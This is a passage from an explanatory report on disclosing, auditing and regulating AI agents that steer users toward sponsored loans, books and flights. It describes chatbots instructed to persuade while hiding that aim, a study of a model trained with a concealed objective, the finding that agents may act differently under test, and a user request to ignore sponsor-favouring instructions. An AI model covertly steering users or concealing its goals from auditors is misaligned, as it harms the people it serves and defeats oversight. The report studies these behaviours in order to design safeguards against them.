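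Placement alone had very little effect. The result for the search version was not significantly above chance, and the two placement versions did not differ significantly. Adding persuasion to the chat version raised the result by 34 percentage points, so a rule that only stopped sponsors from buying the top position would not have prevented most of the effect. People in the experiment could choose any of the five books. Placement would matter more if an agent showed a borrower only the top three of 40 loans, because the borrower couldn't choose the other 37.

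The models persuaded people largely by how they described the books. They wrote roughly 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, which often got a flat description or a discouraging caveat. Participants were most likely to choose the sponsored book in conversations where the model had described the alternatives this way. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Outright false claims were rare, so fact-checking would have caught little of this persuasion.

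The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of four, so labels may help somewhat. Salvi and colleagues tested the labels and warning in a separate study about three weeks after the unlabelled version, so the two groups of participants may have differed. More than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book after being warned that the chatbot would promote some products.

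The detection score of 35.1% may understate how many people noticed the labels, because the survey asked whether participants had noticed any "bias", and some might not have counted an openly labelled promotion as biased. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

The experiment doesn't show that persuasion left readers worse off. People who had been persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead. After the researchers explained what had happened, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion group. However, a borrower who takes a more expensive loan loses money, while a reader may still enjoy a novel chosen under pressure.

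Deployers must also decide what counts as sponsored. Sellers now design web pages to get AI systems to cite them, a practice called generative engine optimisation, so they can influence an answer without paying the deployer. *Position* (2026), a paper on governing this practice, proposes labelling an answer when a source it relies on contains signals such as affiliate links. It warns that too many labels can backfire and recommends testing them first. This approach would not catch a favourable review that a seller paid for if the page showed no trace of the payment.

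### Telling people what the agent is trying to do

Disclosing the chatbot's intent worked much better. The remaining participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw a card that began, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. Their support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups.

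These participants argued back more and found the chatbot more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it, which would give a deployer a reason to avoid such a disclosure. The researchers can't say which part of the card produced the effect, and they warn that it may fade once people have seen many such cards.

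Another approach is to point out manipulation as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a chatbot tried to shift people's beliefs on one of eight topics. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal for people without help, but only 3.3 points when the interface flagged manipulative tactics. Confidence rose by about the same amount in both groups. An interface like this might catch an agent disparaging a rival lender, but it would have no text to flag if the agent never mentioned that lender.

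### Why a label failed where quoted instructions worked

In the book experiment, the labels and warning removed about a sixth of the effect that persuasion had added. In the policy experiment, the intent disclosure removed about half. This may be because participants learned different things. Readers could tell from the "Sponsored" label which book someone wanted to sell, but not that the chatbot had been instructed to make that book sound better than the rest. In the policy experiment, people could read the chatbot's goal, method and instructions on a card, in the deployer's words.

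The tasks also differed. People often have views on public policy and can think of objections, but a reader who has never heard of any of five novels has little basis for objecting and may see no harm in taking the promoted one. Choosing a book and moving a slider are also different measures, so comparing a sixth with a half is rough at best. Showing shoppers the chatbot's quoted instructions would help to separate these explanations.

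It isn't clear that either result would hold for loans or medical treatments. Like the book reader, a borrower probably has no opinion about most lenders. But she knows she wants to pay less, so learning that the agent favours lenders who pay commission gives her a good reason to get another quote. A patient has fewer ways to act on a similar warning, since a second opinion may take weeks.

Disclosure can also reduce persuasion without improving decisions. The policy chatbot was instructed to use facts and evidence, yet the intent disclosure reduced its estimated influence on all 60 issues. A similar card might make an agent less effective at encouraging people to keep taking their blood-pressure tablets. In the American test of mortgage disclosures, the disclosures put borrowers off brokers' loans that cost no more than the alternatives.

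### When disclosure makes the advice worse

Disclosure can also change the adviser's behaviour. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by asking people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar briefly from a distance, while their advisers could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

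Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. The estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict earned less than those who didn't, and their advisers earned more.

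Cain and his co-authors suggested that advisers may exaggerate after a disclosure because they expect listeners to discount what they hear, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. A language model presumably feels no guilt, and Salvi and colleagues found that their chatbots used nearly the same tactics with and without labels. But the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

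But the researchers kept the chatbots' instructions fixed. A deployer whose sales fell after it added labels could tell its agent to push harder. If the deployer trained the agent on completed sales, the agent might learn to compensate for the labels without being told to. A regulator that requires disclosure should therefore also check whether the advice changes afterwards.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it, partly because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. They felt less pressure when they could decide in private. Users may also feel less pressure with an AI agent, since refusing its advice would not offend anyone.

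### Publishing the rule that ranks the options

Economic theory suggests that publishing an honest selection rule does not always help users. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) models a platform that controls which product is prominent and what the platform recommends. Some consumers search further, while others are captive. If consumers start with a moderate belief about the favoured product, helping them understand how products become prominent can benefit both them and the platform. Also making the recommendation algorithm transparent then helps the platform further but reverses the consumers' gains.

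An example adapted from Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows how a published rule can help a biased adviser. Suppose lender A suits 30 of every 100 borrowers. A borrower gains £100 from choosing A if it suits her and loses £100 if it doesn't, so without more information she should avoid it. If she suspects that a platform recommends A to everyone, she should ignore its recommendation.

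Now suppose the platform publicly commits to recommending lender A to the 30 borrowers it suits and to 30 of the other 70. The recommendation is right half the time, which is just enough to make it worth following. Lender A gets 60 customers instead of none. Thirty borrowers gain £100 and thirty lose £100, so together they are no better off than if they had all avoided A. The platform's biased recommendation is credible because the platform has been completely open about its rule.

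This is a reason to examine the rule itself as well as whether the deployer publishes it. A rule that recommended A only to the 30 borrowers it suits would have gained them a total of £3,000.

Users must also be able to find and understand the rule. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) reports a small UK study of an AI adviser that explained how it ranked laptops. The adviser's main transparency feature caused the most severe usability problem, and participants found some features only after a moderator prompted them. The study tested one system without comparing it to another, so a better design might have avoided these problems. Laptops have clear specifications, which makes their ranking easier to explain than a ranking of medical treatments.

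### Asking for the comparison yourself

Users can also give the agent their own selection rule. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight-booking test with a short request added to the user's message. They tried four versions of the request on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models.

| What the user added | Sponsored choices, open-weight models | Sponsored choices, OpenAI models |
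|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

These are large effects for a request of at most 30 tokens, or roughly 20 words. For GPT-4o, the table request reduced sponsored recommendations from 45% to zero, while an instruction from the deployer to serve only the customer reduced them to 26%. The result held when each of three models judged the answers, although the rate without any request ranged from 47% to 71% across judges.

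The table may not be the main reason the most successful request worked. That request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and this instruction did nearly as well without a table. The test was also easy to pass by choosing on price, because the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as a similar alternative. Someone who used the same request to buy home insurance could end up with the cheaper policy that doesn't cover the cost of finding a leak.

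A more basic limit is that the model had only two flights to consider and was shown both. Asking for "every flight" can't reveal a flight that the deployer kept out of the candidate pool. Maier and colleagues also didn't test any of the requests with users in financial trouble, to whom the two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials. They argue that teaching people to ask for a comparison would be cheap, but doubt that it would help someone in that position.

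Comparing two agents may reveal some of what each left out. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 answers from popular AI systems to real shopping questions. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared an average of only 5.4% of the source websites they displayed, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none. A user who asks both will probably see more of the market. But each agent displays only the sources it selects, so even two long lists don't show the full candidate pool.

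### Which disclosures the law requires

Regulators have dealt with biased rankings before. In the early 1980s, American Airlines and United owned the two main computer systems that US travel agents used to book flights, and these systems listed their owners' flights first. Travel agents booked most flights from the first screen, so rivals lost passengers. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system.

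In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board banned computer reservation systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights and required them to give their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. The US dropped these rules in 2004, after the airlines sold their stakes in the systems. The EU's version, last revised in 2009, also requires a neutral and comprehensive display of the flights that participating airlines supply.

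These regulations made the selection rule public and restricted what it could be, but a system's owner could choose a neutral-sounding criterion that still favoured its own timetable. A ban on biased ordering suited a screen of flight times, where order was the main way to steer a travel agent. An AI agent could list flights in neutral order and still steer the user by describing only one of them warmly.

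Newer EU law requires wider disclosure but leaves companies freer to choose how they rank. Since 2020, the Platform-to-Business Regulation has required online platforms to tell businesses that sell through them which main parameters determine ranking, why those parameters matter more than others, and how payment can affect ranking. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that later laws cover much of what it requires.

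Since 2022, the Consumer Rights Directive has required online marketplaces to give consumers similar information about ranking, but this duty doesn't extend to most financial services or to healthcare. The broader Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers services that let consumers search different sellers' products by "keyword, phrase or other input", which seems to include asking an agent for a loan. It also bans search results that hide paid advertising or payment for a higher rank. But a company can comply by publishing its general ranking parameters, without telling a borrower why it dropped a particular lender.

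Insurance law requires a little more disclosure. Under the EU's Insurance Distribution Directive, an intermediary must tell customers whether its advice is based on a fair analysis of a sufficiently large number of policies. If the advice isn't, and the intermediary isn't tied to particular insurers, it must name the insurers it deals with. Customers can then at least see which insurers it didn't consider.

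Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. Such a notice changed nothing in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a better model, because those rules require advertisers to name the sponsor and, when they use personal data for targeting, explain the logic behind it.

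| Rule | Identity | Sponsorship | Intent | Selection rule | Candidate pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline display rules | No | No | No | Yes | Participating airlines only, in the EU |
| EU platform and marketplace rules | No | Yes | No | Main parameters | No |
| EU insurance distribution rules | No | Some conflicts | No | No | Names of insurers, in some cases |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | No | No | No | No |

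No rule in the table requires a deployer to disclose what it told its agent to achieve, although intent disclosure has the best experimental support of the five. The rules only partly cover the candidate pool, and no experiment described here tested whether disclosing it helps people choose better.

### A specimen for one loan

Suppose a woman asks an agent for the cheapest £10,000 loan over three years. The agent recommends lender A, and its deployer shows her this notice:

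| What it discloses | Wording |
|---|---|
| Candidate pool | "We searched 15 of about 40 lenders. We have no agreement with the other 25, and some may be cheaper. Twelve lenders gave quotes, two declined and one did not reply. We are showing you the three cheapest quotes. Tap to see the other nine." |
| Selection rule | "We ranked the quotes by the total you would repay, including fees. Lender A would cost you £11,116 and lender B £11,182." |
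| Intent | "We told the agent: 'Find the lowest total cost. Ignore what lenders pay us.'" |
| Sponsorship | "Lender A will pay us £100 if you accept this loan. Lender B would have paid us £250." |
| Identity | "This is an AI agent." |

The candidate pool comes first in the notice because it is the part she could not have worked out herself. She can try a few of the 25 missing lenders before she signs, and she can use the other nine quotes to check that the agent did not drop a cheaper one. The commissions show that in this case the deployer recommended the loan that paid it less. All of this assumes that the notice is true, which she can't confirm from the notice alone.

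## Rights to inspect and test the agent

The borrower's notice doesn't show whether the deployer's claims are true. It would look the same if the deployer had searched ten lenders instead of fifteen, or had given the agent a different instruction from the one it published. To check the claims, someone must compare them with what the agent did. An audit right is an enforceable entitlement to do this, by inspecting the agent's records or testing the agent.

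### Why one user cannot see a tilt

Suppose an agent often has to choose between two equally good loans, and only one of the lenders pays the deployer. A neutral agent would recommend that lender's loan 50% of the time, but this agent recommends it 55% of the time.

An examiner might accept a 5% chance of accusing a neutral agent and want an 80% chance of catching this one. The number of test questions she needs is

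n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780.

The square roots measure how much a single answer varies by chance. The multiplier 1.96 comes from the 5%, and 0.84 comes from the 80%. Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of questions, because the gap is squared.

| How often the agent recommends the sponsored loan | Questions needed to detect it |
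|---|---|
| 52% | About 4,900 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 190 |
| 70% | About 47 |

A borrower who asked for one recommendation a month would need 65 years to detect that an agent was recommending sponsored loans 55% of the time instead of 50%. If she stopped after a year, having seen seven sponsored loans out of 12, she would have learned almost nothing, because a neutral agent would show her at least seven about 39% of the time. The sponsor does notice the difference, because it gains 50,000 extra customers over a million recommendations.

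She could write a program that asked the same question 780 times in an afternoon, but she would learn about only one question, and the answer can change each time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked the same systems each of their shopping questions three times. When they compared two of ChatGPT's answers to the same question, on average only 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. (The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the answers sometimes used different names for the same product.) A proper test needs hundreds of different, realistic cases and some way of knowing what a neutral agent would have recommended in them, and few users have either.

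### What an examiner can open

An audit right is worth more or less depending on what it lets the examiner see.

| Level of access | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, meaning the agent's answers to test questions | Whether the agent favours sponsors, or serves some users worse than others | Why it does so, and what it left out |
| Logs of searches, quotes and exclusions | Which lenders or studies the agent dropped, and when | Anything the deployer didn't record |
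| Instructions and commercial contracts | What the deployer asked for, and what it earns from each choice | Whether the agent follows its instructions |
| Model internals, such as weights and training data | A bias that came from training and appears in no instruction | A bias that comes from a restricted candidate pool |

Users normally see only an agent's outputs. European data protection law also entitles them to a copy of their own data, which could include past conversations. One person's history is nearly useless on its own, but 780 people could pool theirs. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and their histories would show what the agent recommended but not what it rejected.

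Academic researchers also work mostly with outputs, and even those are hard to collect properly. Many send their test questions through an API, the connection a company provides for software developers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to the API and the consumer website a fraction of a second apart. On average, ChatGPT's two versions shared only 12.0% of the source websites they displayed, and Gemini's shared 14.8%. The researchers don't say what caused the gap, because the models behind the two versions may have differed. But an auditor who tested only the API might approve a system that consumers never use.

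ChatGPT's API lists the pages that its search returns, which the website hides. The search returned an average of 37 pages per question, and the answer cited about three. Gemini's API doesn't list these pages, so an outsider can't make the same comparison there. To test the websites, the researchers had to automate a browser and route it through household internet connections, which a deployer could try to block. A legal right of access would remove that obstacle.

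Independent auditors can see whatever a statute or their contract with the deployer allows. Regulators can usually demand the most information, including the contracts that set commissions, but only from firms they supervise.

Access to model internals helps most when the bias comes from training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The experiment was small. A deployer that wants to favour a sponsor can do so far more easily by adding a sentence to the prompt, so an examiner looking for commercial steering should probably read the instructions and contracts first.

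### Changing one thing at a time

An examiner can learn more from each question by using a paired test. She writes a realistic case, copies it and changes one attribute, such as the borrower's postcode or whether a lender pays commission. She then runs both versions of each case under the same conditions and looks at the pairs in which the answers differ.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) tested AI travel agents in this way. One language model wrote a message recommending a hotel and flight package, knowing the commission it would earn. A comparison message listed only the facts about the package. A second model played the traveller and read both messages, and a fixed rule converted its impressions into a decision to accept or refuse.

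In eight of 270 pairs, one of the models that played the traveller accepted the package after the sales message but refused it after the factual one. It never did the reverse. If the message made no difference, each of those eight pairs would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁸, or less than 1%. Eight pairs were enough because the others, in which the decision didn't change, provide no evidence about the direction of any effect.

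The result is weak evidence of how often real travellers would be steered. Liu chose cases in which the traveller was close to changing their mind, so the effect on ordinary customers would be smaller, and nobody has checked that the simulated travellers decide as people do. The factual message also had no sales language, so salesmanship may have caused part of the effect and the commission only the rest. A better test would use the same tone in both messages.

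Examiners can also vary what sellers write. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) measures how much providers' descriptions of their own software tools affect which tool an agent picks. A bank could similarly word its product feed to influence an agent's choice.

Paired tests don't show what a neutral agent would do. If an agent recommends its sponsor 70% of the time, the deployer can reply that the sponsor offers the best loans. The examiner can rule out this explanation with random assignment, tossing a coin in each test case to decide which of two lenders the agent will treat as the sponsor. Over many cases each lender is the sponsor about half the time, so the quality of their loans can't explain a preference for whichever one is paying. Wu and colleagues did this with airlines, and Salvi and colleagues did it with books.

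An outsider can't test a live agent by swapping lenders' names, because only the deployer can change what the agent is told about commissions. The examiner therefore needs a test copy with the deployer's real instructions, and she must swap the names wherever those instructions mention them. If she wrote the instructions herself, the test would show whether the model follows instructions but not how the deployer behaves.

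### Planting facts and replaying choices

An examiner can test directly for omissions, which neither of these methods does, by planting a fact that clearly belongs in the answer and counting how often the agent mentions it. The fact could be an invented lender with the lowest total cost or a large trial that found no effect. This test measures recall, the same measure that identified the screening tools that rejected relevant trials.

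Planting facts can also separate disloyalty from incompetence. Suppose the examiner plants the cheapest lender in 400 cases. In half of them the lender pays a high commission, and the agent omits it 10% of the time. In the other half the lender pays no commission, and the agent omits it 30% of the time. The 10% is ordinary error, and the extra 20 points are steering. But the examiner learns only about the kinds of fact she thought to plant. She also has to plant them in a closed test copy, since an invented trial in a real medical database could mislead a doctor.

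Replay uses real cases instead. The examiner applies the deployer's published selection rule to the logged quotes that an agent received for a past customer. If the rule was "lowest total cost first", she can check in seconds whether the three loans the customer saw were the three cheapest. Repeating this check for thousands of customers would show how often the agent departed from its rule and which lenders gained. She can then run the agent again on the same quotes, with the commissions shuffled among the lenders, to test whether commissions influence its choices.

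She would need to replay each case several times, since the agent may answer differently each time, and the deployer would have to keep the version of the model it used at the time. Replay also can't reveal a lender that never entered the pool or an exclusion the deployer left out of the log.

### Sealing the pool before the ranking

A deployer that expects an audit might edit its logs. Cryptographic commitment makes such edits detectable by using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing even one digit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same fingerprint.

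Once the agent has collected its quotes, the deployer's system adds a long random number to the list, computes the fingerprint of the two together and sends that fingerprint to the borrower's phone. The agent ranks the loans only after this. The random number stops anyone from working out the quotes from the fingerprint by trying likely combinations. If the borrower or an auditor later asks to see the quotes, the deployer must produce the list and the random number, and anyone can check that they give the same fingerprint.

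This proves that the list hasn't changed since the deployer sealed it, but not that the list was complete. A dishonest deployer could rank the loans in private, delete an inconvenient lender and seal what was left. The lenders could help, because each has a record of the quotes it sent. A lender that quoted £10,900 and is missing from the sealed list can prove the omission, and it has a motive to complain because it lost a customer. Medicine has no equivalent of the lender when an agent leaves out a clinical trial, so an auditor would have to rerun the agent's saved search and compare the results.

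### Why automatic checkers miss what is absent

An agent may give millions of answers a year, so auditors will want software to read them. The usual tool is an AI judge, a second language model that compares an answer with its source and flags problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on notes from AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write them up.

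The researchers built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was intact, and the other had one fact missing, added or altered. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, where guessing would give 50%. Eight judge designs scored 79% to 94% when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when one was missing.

The likely reason is that the judge can check an invented symptom against the transcript, but an omission leaves no text in the note to check. Rewording the question, taking votes among several judges and optimising the prompt automatically all made little difference. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one helped.

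| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the judges that scored whole notes | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The best method missed more than 60% of the omissions, and all of them performed poorly when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. Most of the tests used one family of models with no time to reason. A judge from a second family caught about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms, but it was much better at spotting additions. Fox and colleagues' company runs judges of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has little to gain from reporting that its own judge scored 52% on omissions.

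People may not do much better. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages and caught a quarter to a third of the problems planted in them, though they caught omissions about as often as errors.

An auditor can use a weak checker to estimate how many of an agent's answers have omissions, though not to list which ones do. Suppose a checker catches 24.6% of omissions, has a false alarm rate of 2.7% and flags 8% of the agent's answers. The true share of answers with an omission is then about (8 − 2.7)/(24.6 − 2.7), or 24%. This works only if the checker does as well on the agent's answers as it did in the test that produced those two rates. Fox and colleagues found that the cut-offs they had set on their own notes did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes, so the auditor would have to plant omissions in the agent's answers and measure the rates again.

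Their remedy is also the best argument for a right to see logs. With a log of the candidate pool, an examiner can check whether each lender in it appears in the answer, which is easier than asking generally whether anything is missing. An examiner who has only the answer must first work out which lenders the pool should have contained.

She must also decide which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, based its standard on doctors' past behaviour. It trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a doctor would include in the summary of the stay. For a new patient, the system picks the 100 sentences a doctor would be most likely to include, and a language model checks whether the AI's summary covers them.

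Two doctors then reviewed the system's top ten candidates for each of 25 admissions, mixed with candidates from a rival system that used a language model to judge importance. The doctors did not know which system each candidate came from.

| System | Omissions confirmed by at least one doctor | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|
| OmitEHR | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 71 of 250 (28.4%) |
| Language model judging importance | 83 of 250 (33.2%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |

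In 24 of the 25 AI summaries, the OmitEHR software found at least one omission that both doctors considered clinically meaningful. But the doctors disagreed about half of the omissions that at least one of them confirmed, so a regulator that wanted to penalise omissions would need a written standard or a panel to decide which ones count.

The study can't show how many omissions the system missed, because counting them would have required the doctors to read every record in full, at about 580 sentences per record. The doctors also saw a language model's short explanation beside each candidate, which may have swayed them.

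The method would work poorly in finance. Hospital summaries are a reasonable guide to what doctors think other doctors need to know, but financial advisers' past recommendations rarely mention fees, so a system trained on them would learn to leave fees out.

### Which laws give a right to look

Liu points out that EU, American and Chinese rules forbid manipulating or deceiving consumers but don't specify how to measure either. Several laws let somebody inspect an AI system, but most were written to address other harms.

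The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

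This right is more useful to someone refused a loan than to someone given a skewed recommendation. If an agent recommends a loan and the borrower accepts it, the deployer can argue that she made the decision. Her case would be stronger if the agent acted on its own. Even then, she would learn how her income affected the result, but not necessarily which lender had paid for a place on the list. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system, a category that includes credit scoring. That right will probably have little effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply in December 2027.

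The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer. At the end of August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service, including its advertising system, undergo independent audits and publish a repository of ads. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data, and other researchers may collect publicly accessible data from the interface.

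These rights concern systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to society. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think these include risks to online shoppers, so a researcher could plausibly ask for data to test whether ChatGPT steers people towards advertisers. It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may still fall within the risk assessment as a related system. A broker's agent with 200,000 users is far below the threshold.

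In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that from January 2028, developers with more than $500m in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

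*IL SB0315* on LegiScan summarises an Illinois bill about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and critical safety incidents. A developer could pass an audit under the bill without the auditor checking whether its agent favours lenders in return for payment, so the audit would give a borrower no information about her loan.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would create a public registry of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A registry might make it easier to find a competent auditor, but it doesn't require any deployer to hire one.

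Financial regulators have the strongest existing powers. The FCA can demand documents from firms it authorises and order an independent expert's review at the firm's expense. It could use these powers today to examine the instructions that a British bank gives its agent. The powers don't cover technology companies that the FCA doesn't regulate, and only the regulator can use them. A customer can complain but can't make the FCA investigate.

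An audit duty also achieves little if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published audits. The law covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers decide whether theirs do, so nobody outside could tell which of the other 373 were breaking the law.

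### Labels with a test behind them

In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (The Regulatory Review, July 2026), the legal scholars Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher propose requiring shopping agents to carry "algorithmic nutrition labels" in a standard format. A label would show which sources an agent consults, how it weights its recommendations and whether it favours affiliated sellers. Outside auditors would verify the label. They also want people to be able to move their preferences and history to a rival agent and to switch off automation when a purchase matters to them personally. Because the technology changes quickly, the rules would expire unless lawmakers renewed them.

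The National Law Review reports that Bartholomew has since discussed how such safeguards would apply to mortgages, insurance and investments, along with protections against self-dealing. It gives the example of an agent that applies for a higher-rate mortgage because the lender pays a referral fee.

A label in a standard format would make agents comparable. A deployer can change an agent's behaviour overnight by editing a line of its prompt, so the label would need a date and a version number, and the agent would need a new test after every significant change.

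The label would also need a measurement. A warning such as "May favour affiliated sellers" would be uninformative because it would soon appear on every label. Liu's test produces a figure that could go on a label, such as 7.7 extra sales for every 100 pairs of messages. That number came from simulated travellers, so it shouldn't go on a label yet. But a regulator could define a standard set of test cases, much as governments define the driving cycle behind a car's fuel-economy rating, and require disclosure of how often each loan agent recommended a randomly chosen sponsor.

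### Secrets, fees and small firms

Protecting trade secrets, which deployers will raise as an objection to audits, is a good reason not to publish everything but a weak reason to refuse an inspection, since auditors and regulators can work in confidence. Commission rates are confidential, and a ranking formula may have been expensive to develop, but auditors can test outputs without seeing the formula. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

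Sellers might do more harm with the published details than competitors would. *Advertising to Agents* acknowledges that its measurements could help providers tune their descriptions to attract agents. Auditors can reduce this risk by publishing their results and general method while keeping the test cases private. Private test cases also make it harder for a deployer to train its agent to pass. Since an agent may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, auditors should also compare their results with logs of real customers' use.

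The objection about money is more serious, because an auditor chosen and paid by the deployer has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois ban on financial interests doesn't change who pays the fee. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

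The same arrangement would suit AI agents. Deployers could pay into a fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors and repeat a sample of their tests. Software is much easier to retest than a chimney's emissions, provided the deployer has kept the version the auditor examined.

Small firms have a fair complaint about the cost of testing. The software is cheap, since OmitEHR checks a summary for 3 to 13 cents and 1,000 checks would cost at most $130. People cost more, and two doctors who each spent five minutes on each of 250 candidates would need about 42 hours in total. A broker with 200 customers also needs the same 780 questions to detect a five-point tilt as one with two million.

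Exempting small deployers altogether would leave a large gap. A small broker usually builds its agent on a large company's model, and an audit of that company wouldn't cover the broker's own prompt or commissions. The broker could instead keep logs in a standard format and let the regulator run the tests. With few customers at risk, the regulator might ask only the 47 questions enough to detect a 70% tilt, then ask more if the answers looked odd.

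## Liability, redress and compensation when the agent fails

Even if an examiner proves that an agent favours its sponsors, borrowers may still be left with expensive loans. Someone has to make the deployer pay or stop it from operating. An institutional backstop is a body or rule outside the agent that prevents, compensates for or punishes its failures. Licensing authorities, courts, ombudsmen and insurers can serve as backstops.

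### Trusting the rules around the agent

Most people can't tell whether a pharmacist has given them the right drug, but they take it because they know pharmacists need a licence and can lose it. In *Production of Trust* (1986), the sociologist Lynne Zucker called this institution-based trust.

Dowding and Taylor (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* that people who delegate decisions to software need institution-based trust. A user delegates because the software can draw on more knowledge than she has or works faster, so she can't check everything it does without losing the benefit. Publishing the code would help if the software followed a few simple rules, but nobody can trace how a large model reaches each decision. They therefore look to institutions that produce and spread useful judgements about such systems. These judgements would help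 people choose sensibly whether to use a system and which one, though Dowding and Taylor don't expect the institutions to align every system with its user.

Trust based on institutions can be warranted, for example if a regulator withdraws the licence of any loan agent that favours sponsors and borrowers avoid unlicensed agents. But this works only if borrowers know which agents the regulator covers. In Yonder's survey, many of the people with the most trust in AI wrongly believed they could make a formal complaint about a general-purpose tool, so they were relying on an institution that didn't protect them.

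### Does a safety net make people careless?

One objection to a compensation backstop is that it may lead people to rely more on an agent without making the agent better. Economists call it moral hazard when protection against a loss leads people to take more risk. Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache (2002) studied 61 countries and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. Savers with insured deposits have little reason to ask how their bank lends, and users with a right to compensation may likewise stop checking what an agent recommends.

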